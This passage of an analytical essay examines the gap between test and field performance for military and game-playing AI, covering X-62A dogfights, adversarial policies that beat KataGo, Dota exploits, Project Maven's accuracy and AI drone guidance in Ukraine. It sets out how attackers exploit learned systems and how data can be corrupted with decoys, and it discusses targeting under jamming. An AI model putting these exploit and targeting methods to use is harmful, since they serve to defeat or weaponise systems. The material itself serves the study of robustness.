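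The two pilots in the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI could fly close to another aircraft under test conditions, though a later section discusses how much safe flights can prove. The developers had trained the programs to follow safety requirements and combat training rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the earlier simulations, in which the AI consistently beat human pilots, had no rules to stop it from overloading the airframe. The team added these rules before the live flights.

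The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. (Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that all 21 flights took place before the dogfights.) Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that engineers could load new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions in the air.

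The 100,000 changed lines of code could mean that the original software transferred badly, or that the team could correct problems quickly. We can't tell which from the total, because it doesn't separate changes to the learned policies from changes to the software around them. Either way, the AI that faced a human pilot in September had been developed through months of work with a real aircraft. Racing drones improved in a similar way, through more work in the simulator using data from real flights.

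Hefron said after the dogfights that there were still gaps between simulated and real tests. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said some of the AI's behaviour differed from what the testers had expected. He defined trust in the programme as achieving the aims of a dogfight while following the established norms for flying one safely.

### Who won?

Officials refused to give the win-loss record, citing national security. An air force would have reasons to keep either a good or a bad record secret, so we can infer very little from the refusal. Without the record, outsiders cannot calculate the sim-to-real gap.

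The best public evidence comes from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters, he said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). It is unclear whether he meant simulated fights, real ones or both. He attributed the advantage to reaction time, saying that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second and the AI a microsecond. The microsecond figure is probably far too low, since the AlphaDogfight programs acted once every 20 milliseconds, but even that is about ten times as fast as a person.

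On 2 May 2024 Kendall flew in the X-62A during mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are 'Roughly an Even Fight'* reports that the flight tested three versions of the AI in about 10 to 12 situations, against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Kendall called the result "roughly an even fight", thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, and said it was not yet ready to deploy. Because he strongly supported the technology, his statement that the AI had not clearly won is more believable than a claim of victory would have been. But it is one passenger's account of a single flight, with only about four situations for each version.

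We cannot use the change from 5–0 to an even fight to measure any loss of performance outside the simulator, because the programs, the pilot and the rules all changed along with the aircraft between 2020 and 2024. The new rules alone could account for some of the difference, since they limited the violent manoeuvres and head-on attacks that had worked well in the simulator. The two results are still consistent with a substantial loss.

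### Finding the opponent

The X-62A's AI kept one of the simulator's biggest advantages even in the air. According to Search, it did not use sensors to locate its opponent. The opposing aircraft sent it the necessary data directly, possibly in fewer than 100 numbers. Sensors on an operational fighter can produce megabits of data per second, and designers have to decide how to process all of it before a policy can use it.

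Real sensors also fail in ways that a little random noise does not reproduce. A radar warning receiver may report a threat that isn't there. Radar can give ambiguous readings of distance and speed. An infrared camera may lose a target that has too little contrast with the sky. If an aircraft loses GPS, it has to rely on inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up the aircraft's movements and can drift by 0.8 nautical miles per hour or more. After half an hour, that estimate could be off by about 2,400 feet, nearly the length of AlphaDogfight's gun zone.

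*Search* adds that the X-62A had not faced a contested environment or an uncooperative adversary. The 2023 dogfights therefore only partly answered Afina's 2020 objection that the winning program had full awareness of the situation. The AI flew a real aircraft against a real pilot, but it still received that pilot's position.

Other tests also simulated part of the fight. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) describes flights in which the AI chose the heading, speed and altitude of a full-size L-29 jet against a virtual adversary.

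The Air Force began to remove this advantage in April 2026, in a test programme called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, a Lockheed Martin sensor that finds and tracks aircraft by their infrared radiation. An AI program used the sensor's data to steer the X-62A into position against a live T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) reports that the aircraft made 27 intercepts under AI control over eight flights. The company says that integrating the AI with the aircraft and testing it on the ground took three months.

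In *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Chase Kohler, a spokesman for the Air Force wing at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the AI had locked onto the targets itself. In the 2024 dogfights, he said, humans had locked onto the target while the AI flew the aircraft. Search describes the earlier system slightly differently, but in both accounts the AI had not found its own opponent before this test.

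The table sets out what was real at each stage.

| Test | AI's aircraft | Opponent | How the AI located the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Human pilot in a simulator | Exact data from the simulator |
| First X-62A flights, December 2022 | Real | Simulated | Simulated data |
| X-62A dogfights, September 2023 | Real | Crewed F-16 | Data supplied by the opponent |
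| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Real | Crewed T-38 | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

HAVE HEAT is a major step because the AI had to act on what a real sensor could detect. The 27 intercepts are hard to interpret as a success rate, because neither Lockheed nor the Air Force says how many attempts the AI made, how far away the T-38 was at the start, or whether its pilot tried to escape. An intercept is also less demanding than a dogfight, since the AI has to reach a good position but doesn't have to keep a hard-turning opponent within a degree of its nose. An infrared sensor measures direction well but doesn't measure distance directly, whereas AlphaDogfight's programs were always given the exact distance. Nobody has published a result for an AI relying on its own sensors in the contest's original task, a gun fight against a good pilot.

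### What carried over

These tests are strong evidence that skill learned in simulation can be useful in a real aircraft. The programs had practised dogfighting in what Hefron called "billions" of simulations, and they controlled a real fighter on the first attempt without major problems. If virtual training generally transferred poorly, that attempt would probably have gone much worse. Nine months later, the programs were flying nose-to-nose against a human.

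Afina's narrower claim, that the 5–0 result did not show readiness for the battlefield, has held up better. Kendall still considered the AI unready almost four years later. By then the developers had added safety rules and corrected the software, but the AI did not pursue a live target with an onboard sensor until almost two years after that. Progress was quick by the standards of military aviation, but Search writes that ACE took tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of specialists. New programs may need less time now that the testing system exists. A team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a new type of neural network and had it flying live within six months.

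The F-16 may also be a relatively easy case. Engineers have decades of data on how it flies, and its control system already corrects many disturbances. The Air Force hopes to buy more than a thousand collaborative combat aircraft, pilotless jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. If developers know less about how these new jets handle, the first real flights may differ more from simulation.

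### Beyond visual range

The X-62A is a single research aircraft, which limits how much real experience it can provide. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program was flying an F-16 modified under VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), a joint project with the Air Force. The modification automates the flight controls and sensors of a standard F-16 without changing its core software. A pilot on board monitors the AI and can take control with a switch. The Air Force has converted several F-16s this way, so it should be able to collect flight data faster and fly more than one AI-controlled aircraft at a time.

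The announcement mainly describes the test aircraft and gives no combat results. Valpiani, who had moved to DARPA to manage the work, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare". The phrase goes back to the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Fog is uncertainty about the situation, mostly the partial observability discussed earlier. Friction is the accumulation of small difficulties that make simple things hard, including delay, damage and equipment that does not respond as expected.

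VENOM aircraft will fly in DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which deals with combat beyond visual range. In this kind of combat, several aircraft on each side use sensors to find one another and fight with missiles from far away. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* says AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range by September 2026, and calls longer-range combat the next step. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports plans to move from flights with one aircraft to flights with several over the next 12 to 24 months. The X-62A is also getting a new radar, and Kohler expected more elaborate tests with it to begin in early 2027.

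Longer range makes hidden information far more important. A few dozen numbers can describe a dogfight between two aircraft almost completely. At long range, sensors may miss some enemy aircraft and detect others without reliably identifying them. An AI may have to fire before it knows how many opponents there are or what weapons they carry. Missiles also take time to arrive, so the AI has to predict what an opponent will do long after its last good observation. According to Search, AIR will study partial observability, uncertainty and changing conditions, which AlphaDogfight left out.

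More realistic sensors will not make the opponent realistic. The human pilots who have flown against the X-62A were colleagues in a planned test, and they had no reason to jam its sensors or feed it false data.

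## What changes when an opponent is trying to make the system fail?

An opponent who wants a system to fail looks for situations it handles badly and creates them as often as possible. A random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, may hit an aircraft at the worst moment, but that does not make the next one any more likely to do so.

A system's average score depends on how often each situation s occurs:

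average score = Σ p(s) × score(s)

In an ordinary test, the tester sets the probabilities p(s) by choosing the sample, but in a fight the enemy sets some of them. Suppose a camera system identifies 95 per cent of trucks in the open but only 20 per cent of trucks under a certain kind of netting. If one truck in twenty in the test has netting, the system scores about 91 per cent. If the enemy learns of the weakness and covers every truck, the score falls to 20 per cent. An enemy who can bring about any situation can reduce the system's average to the lowest value of score(s), which a good test average may conceal.

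*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) compared random and deliberate interference by removing some of the legal moves available to programs playing simplified poker. In the largest version of the game, a program lost 0.09 units per hand with all its moves available, 0.63 when moves were removed at random, and 3.00 when a second learning program chose which ones to remove. Which moves were removed mattered more than how many. In a smaller version, with removals in the same number of situations, the program lost 2.32 per hand when the removals were chosen and 1.03 when they were random. These games are tiny, though, and the attacker could take away its victim's legal moves, which an opponent in Go cannot do.

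### Beating a superhuman Go program with bad moves

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat it using only ordinary moves. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, so it became good at beating KataGo without becoming good at Go. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo on any position, but they didn't need to see its parameters.

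The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, then trained a second attacker with about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training had used. The second attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

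The second attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, many more than it needs to beat the best humans. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

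The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs can beat the attacker. StarCraft strategies form similar cycles, but some researchers had expected cycles in games like Go to fade as players became stronger.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

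KataGo is much harder to beat in normal play. In July 2026 the leading Korean player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match in which KataGo gave him a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points after nearly five hours, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that he then won the series. Knowing the trick appears to be worth more than ten stones, although the versions and settings of KataGo differed.

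Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people could now beat top programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), says he was sure he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this. His claim about AlphaGo is a guess, but human players have beaten at least four other strong programs with the ring attack.

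### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with vulnerable rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence for longer and added two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer suspected that such a network evaluates a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings.

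New attackers beat all three defences often enough to matter:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker, with 65,536 steps of search per move for the defender |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to self-play (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The rows are not a fair ranking, because the transformer was a weaker player to begin with. All three attackers captured rings, using variations that a human would handle easily. Another attacker found a new sequence in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps of search.

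The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that one attacker's success against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched sixteen times as much. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. The defender also beat nearly every attack it had already met, but it did not learn the general lesson that rings can be captured, which amateurs pick up easily.

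KataGo's training site reported in September 2026 that the project had moved to transformer networks. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that this change alone will solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play itself, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions may discourage exploration. If neither copy recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, so KataGo seldom suffers the defeat that would correct the mistake.

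### Ten wins in a row

OpenAI held public Dota 2 games in April 2019 partly to find out whether people could exploit its program. Berner and colleagues report that only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains, so a team that found a successful strategy could repeat it.

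One team won ten games in a row. Even a team with a 20 per cent chance of winning each game would do that only about once in ten million attempts (0.2^10), so luck is a poor explanation. ONE Esports reports that the players avoided group fights and spread out to attack buildings. They killed the computer-controlled soldiers that accompany an attack before the soldiers reached the team's base, which made the buildings there much harder to destroy. They also used invisibility to escape, and the program was slow to defend its most important building.

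Self-play had probably given the program little practice against a team that refused to fight.

An earlier OpenAI program, built for one-against-one play, had similar trouble. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the professional Sumail lost to it 6–0 and called it "unbeatable". Visitors to a tournament then played over 1,000 games against it and found three kinds of tricks that beat it. In one, the player led a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the program's defensive tower fell. After another professional had won with an unusual early purchase, OpenAI added that purchase to the training games.

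Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew a more favourable conclusion from the 2019 event. He said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed opponents. Fewer than one team in a hundred won, which supports his claim. But anyone using a military system would have to worry about opponents like the best of those teams, because an enemy can teach a successful method to everyone else.

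### A children's game

Nim is a much simpler example. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, at least one move makes every count even, and that move wins.

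For example, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9. The remaining heaps are 001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary, which have two ones in the first column, two in the second and four in the third.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a program to play Nim using the method of AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. With five heaps, its network correctly judged who was winning in about 90 per cent of positions. Its accuracy fell to just over 60 per cent with six heaps and to about 50 per cent with seven, which is no better than guessing.

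Even the five-heap program had blind spots, although it gave the correct opening move a probability of 97.9 per cent. If its opponent moves first and mistakenly takes two counters from the heap of 7, the program should reply by taking seven from the heap of 9. Instead, its network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses, and more than four million steps of search did not correct the error. A program that nearly always opens correctly will rarely train on the position that follows this mistake. An opponent can therefore exploit the weakness by deliberately playing a bad move, as in Go.

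Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) presents the Nim result alongside the Go exploits, but the causes seem to be partly different. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network for five-heap Nim with a lookup table, the program identified the best move about twice as often after the same training. In only ten rounds of training, the program also mastered a variant of Nim that doesn't require counting odds and evens. The network therefore seems to have trouble with parity (whether a number is odd or even), where changing one digit can reverse the answer. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because the table was no better than the network at judging who was winning.

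Neural networks may still be able to play Nim despite this result. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) gave a network the previous position as well as the current one. After a million worked examples with 20 heaps, it learned to answer an opponent's move by making every count even again, while a network that saw only the current position did poorly. Riis supplied the correct answers, so it is unclear whether a network could find them through self-play.

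### Denied and corrupted data

Tom Stefanick argues in Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military* that an enemy can also interfere with a system's training years before the fighting starts. A learning system needs many accurately labelled examples to recognise an enemy's radar or vehicles. Enemies try to stop the other side from collecting those examples, or trick it into collecting false ones. By contrast, billions of users supply internet companies with data about themselves, often already labelled, and few of them want to corrupt the result.

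Stefanick considers electronic warfare an especially hard case. Each side tries to use its own sensors and radio links while jamming or deceiving the other's, and both keep adapting, which makes the learning that worked for Go much more difficult. A military can deny its opponent data by not using a radar's wartime settings in peacetime, so that nobody can record them. It can also corrupt the opponent's data by parking dummy vehicles where satellites will photograph them. If analysts label the dummies as real, more pictures of them will reinforce the error. Once one side learns how the other's system works, it can also change its own behaviour, so that old recordings no longer show how it acts.

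Self-play cannot make up for this kind of missing data. It can produce new ways to use a simulated radar, but it cannot reveal a radar setting that the simulator's designers did not know about.

The argument doesn't apply equally to all military AI. Stefanick says that learned systems do well at finding changes in satellite images, such as new construction or shipbuilding, and at recognising activities in large collections of video. Autonomous vehicles have also succeeded, mostly with control rules that engineers wrote using data an enemy cannot easily reach. He explains why enemies can be expected to make learning harder but does not measure by how much. A later section covers the effects of jamming and camouflage on systems in the field.

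### Can the defender keep up?

Developers can put hostile opponents into training, as DeepMind did with the exploiter agents in AlphaStar's league. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took relatively little computing. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Finding enough different attacks takes much more computing, but newer methods may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a system plays badly and doesn't need to train a new opponent for each search. Both teams of Go researchers also suggest training against a varied population of opponents and using a defence that updates while the attacker is still learning. In war, however, a system that learns from the enemy during a battle gives the enemy another chance to feed it false data.

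An attacker may struggle without a copy of the system to practise on. The program that beat KataGo had to practise against a copy of it. It won only 6.1 per cent of games against one superhuman Go program it had not practised against, and 3.5 per cent against another. An enemy without a copy of a combat system would have to experiment in battle, where a failed attempt can mean losing an aircraft and its crew. Secrecy therefore offers protection, but it may not last. Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records alone, and an enemy who captures a working drone can test it as often as they like.

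Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, but results from Go alone cannot show how common such weaknesses are.

People fall for tricks as well. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main landing in France would come near Calais. It is therefore fairer to compare a machine-learning system with the people who would otherwise do the job than with a perfect observer. People can often recognise a trick after falling for it once, whereas a fixed network keeps making the same mistake until somebody retrains it. An air force that installs the same network in a thousand aircraft gives them all the same weakness, although it can also correct them all with one software update.

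## How far do military AI systems fall short of their test results in the field?

A software update can correct a weakness only after somebody notices it, and a recognition program may give no sign that anything is wrong. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a well-known military example in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the Air Force tested a program that had to find missiles in sensor data. The program did well when the sensor viewed a single missile at a slant, but it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time with data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles.

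The 90 per cent figure was the program's confidence in its answers, and Simpson gave no accuracy score for the original data, so the figures don't show that accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 25. A recognition network typically produces a number for each possible category and scales the numbers so that they add up to 1. Engineers treat the largest as the network's confidence. In familiar conditions, a well-adjusted network is right about nine times in ten when its confidence is 90 per cent. This match between confidence and accuracy depends on the data, so distribution shift can destroy it along with the accuracy itself. An operator who ignored every detection below 80 per cent confidence might still have accepted most of the errors.

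The Air Force changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles at once, so the result doesn't show which change made the system do worse. The experiment also had no enemy trying to hide anything. Simpson blamed the training data and did not want the Air Force to give up on automated recognition. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that programs become brittle when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point. The Air Force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side.

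### Jungle, snow and missing turrets

The fullest public record of a military recognition system in use comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson published a book about the project in 2026 after hundreds of interviews.

Accounts of Maven's first months seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the program could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Even after it had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

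Both figures could be true, because they may measure different things. Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, 20 of them military trucks. A detector finds 16 of the trucks, or 80 per cent, and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 980 objects, or about 29. Only 36 per cent of its 45 alerts are right. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were military trucks, the same detector would find 400 of them and raise only 15 false alerts, so 96 per cent of its alerts would be right. A field score can therefore fall sharply just because targets are rarer than in the test, even if the detector recognises each object as well as before.

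*Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that Maven models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the models then failed in Ukraine too. They could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage.

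Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The comparison is valuable because, according to Manson, Maven's developers usually had no human score to compare with. But snow also makes tanks harder for people to see. Without the soldiers' score in snow, we can't tell how much of Maven's drop in accuracy people would have shared.

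The 2021 experiment and the 2024 comparison are too old to be fair estimates of what the best current detectors can do. Newer evidence has fewer numbers. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a program that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson said in 2026 that the program's accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of sea spray could interrupt the tracking on a small drone boat with one camera.

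Some of the loss comes from hardware limits, before weather or enemy action has any effect. A small drone can't carry or power a large computer, so it has to run a smaller network than the one tested in the laboratory. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the best detectors for such hardware perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions.

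An inaccurate detector can still be useful if people check its output. In the example above, an analyst who looks only at the 45 alerts will find 16 of the 20 trucks without inspecting the other 955 objects. By May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to send Ukraine possible targets, euphemistically called "points of interest". Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Maven also combined satellite pictures with many other kinds of intelligence, so these results can't be attributed to the detectors alone.

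### Retraining on battlefield data

Retraining partly reversed the failures in Ukraine. After Maven's detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, the Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies that had built the models. The companies retrained the models, and the scores "started to come back up", Manson told The Wire China, though she did not say how far.

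The improvement from new examples supports the view that distribution shift had caused much of the loss. But training one model might take 10,000 images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and each must be labelled correctly. Maven's first labellers were military volunteers, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures. The agency that now oversees part of the project has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Retraining also takes time, and Manson pointed out that an army would most want fast targeting in the opening days of a war, when it has the fewest pictures of how the enemy fights.

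Ukrainian developers routinely retrain their military AI models. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington policy institute CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes companies that train small models on small datasets from their own combat missions, social media or footage that the defence ministry lets them use in a protected setting. Small models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when Russian troops introduce a new decoy or form of camouflage. Developers outside the war have no such supply of data. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis by a former Finnish naval officer, concludes that data, more than algorithms, limits military AI. One of its studies found that models for recognising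 objects in sonar images failed because the sensor data were poor.

Training on more data may improve a system in some conditions and make it worse in others. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in research on driverless cars, where training on records of crashes taught cars to swerve so violently that they crashed more often. A detector retrained on burnt-out tanks in snow would need another test on working tanks in summer, in case it had become worse at detecting them.

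It is also unclear how much battlefield data has improved combat results. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had retrained public AI models on its own combat data and made its drones three or four times as likely to hit Russian targets. The figure comes from the CSIS study, which attributes the improvement to autonomous navigation. The study did not compare models trained on combat data with otherwise identical models trained on other data.

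### The last few hundred metres

Navigation is the clearest case of AI improving results in the war in Ukraine. Most of Ukraine's small attack drones carry a camera, and a pilot wearing goggles steers by the video until the drone hits its target. Steering by video has two weaknesses. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 12 seconds to cross 300 metres, during which the pilot can't correct its course. The signal can also arrive two or three seconds late, by which time a truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour has moved 28 to 42 metres.

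The pilot still finds the target, then switches on the AI guidance. One algorithm tracks the target in the video while another flies the drone towards it. Both run on board, so the drone can lock on from about a kilometre away, outside the jammer's range, and finish the attack without a radio link.

The CSIS study reports that this raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that a target that used to take eight or nine drones now takes one or two. The two claims are roughly consistent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an attack needs 1/*p* drones on average, which is 8.3 drones at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

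These numbers come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, many of whom want more of the technology, rather than from a controlled trial. The gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that cheap drones usually succeed on 10 to 15 per cent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Writing for the US Army War College, Kirichenko (2025) gives the higher range as the success rate without AI and about 80 per cent as the rate with it. Guidance might therefore roughly double a good pilot's success rate, while a beginner could gain far more. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, cites a claim that even inexperienced operators become up to four times as effective.

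A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. The guidance gets a drone within what operators call a reasonable radius, so it will probably strike the tank but may miss the thin armour where a strike would destroy it. The early success rates may also come from unusually capable units, because when Ukraine began buying drones with AI functions in 2024, they made up only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones it ordered, or 0.5 per cent.

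Use of AI guidance has grown enormously since then. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot says that a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank would have been impossible without it. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) argues that the guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned a volunteer drone pilot in early 2025. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of the American-made Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Neither Axe nor Rozouvan gives a hit rate, but an army short of money and fighting for survival would be unlikely to keep using the guidance on this scale if it didn't work.

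This success is evidence against the idea that learned systems can't work in war, but the learned part of this system does a narrow task. The pilot has already found the target and decided to attack it, so the program only has to follow one object for a few seconds and steer towards it. Like a racing drone, it gets constant feedback and finishes before errors can build up.

CSIS reports that automatic target recognition works well in controlled settings but becomes less precise amid decoys, fog, rain and dense buildings, though it gives no figures for the loss of precision. A later CSIS article, *Defining Autonomy*, argues that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a general goal and carry out the whole mission alone, and that Russia's V2U has come closest.

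### Broken links and failed launches

Several Western drones have done badly in Ukraine or in recent trials. Many of these failures had little to do with machine learning, though commentators sometimes count them against AI.

The clearest example of a gap between test and operational conditions is the X2, a drone from the American company Skydio. It used fixed radio frequencies because its designers had followed US requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. In 2022, Russian jammers cut its radio link and ruined its reputation. A drone with the same radio but no AI would have failed too. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times and built a successor that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

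Fortune (2025) reports that Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone, passed Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024. According to CSIS, the test used seven powerful jammers at once, and the drone then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery for Ukrainian rockets to strike. Shield AI credits software that works out the aircraft's position without GPS. The company reports more than 35 missions and 200 identified targets in 2025, but to judge the drone's performance in the field, we would also need to know how many missions failed and how many of the targets were real.

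The most detailed account of a failure concerns the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. Militarnyi, summarising an investigation by the German newspaper *WELT*, reports that the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, according to a document that Ukraine sent to the German defence ministry. It lists an unstable video link, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls as causes, and says Russian air defences played little part. In earlier front-line tests, catapult problems prevented three-quarters of the drones from launching.

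Of those causes, only target acquisition might involve a fault in a learned model, and even that is uncertain. An internal German military presentation from November 2025 described the drone as having AI for terminal guidance, navigation and finding targets. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that some of these functions were missing from the drones Ukraine tested. Missing functions can't show how well AI works in combat, although a drone without them still falls short of its description.

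Helsing rejects the criticism. It told Bloomberg that the documented share of successful first flights was encouraging, UNITED24 Media reports, and it disputes that Ukraine paused its orders, according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. The German ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, according to UNN's *Ukraine postpones new Helsing drone orders due to testing issues*. Fourteen attacks are also too few to estimate the hit rate precisely, since 5 hits could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent. Ukrainian crews were still flying the HX-2 in combat when a reporter joined them for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

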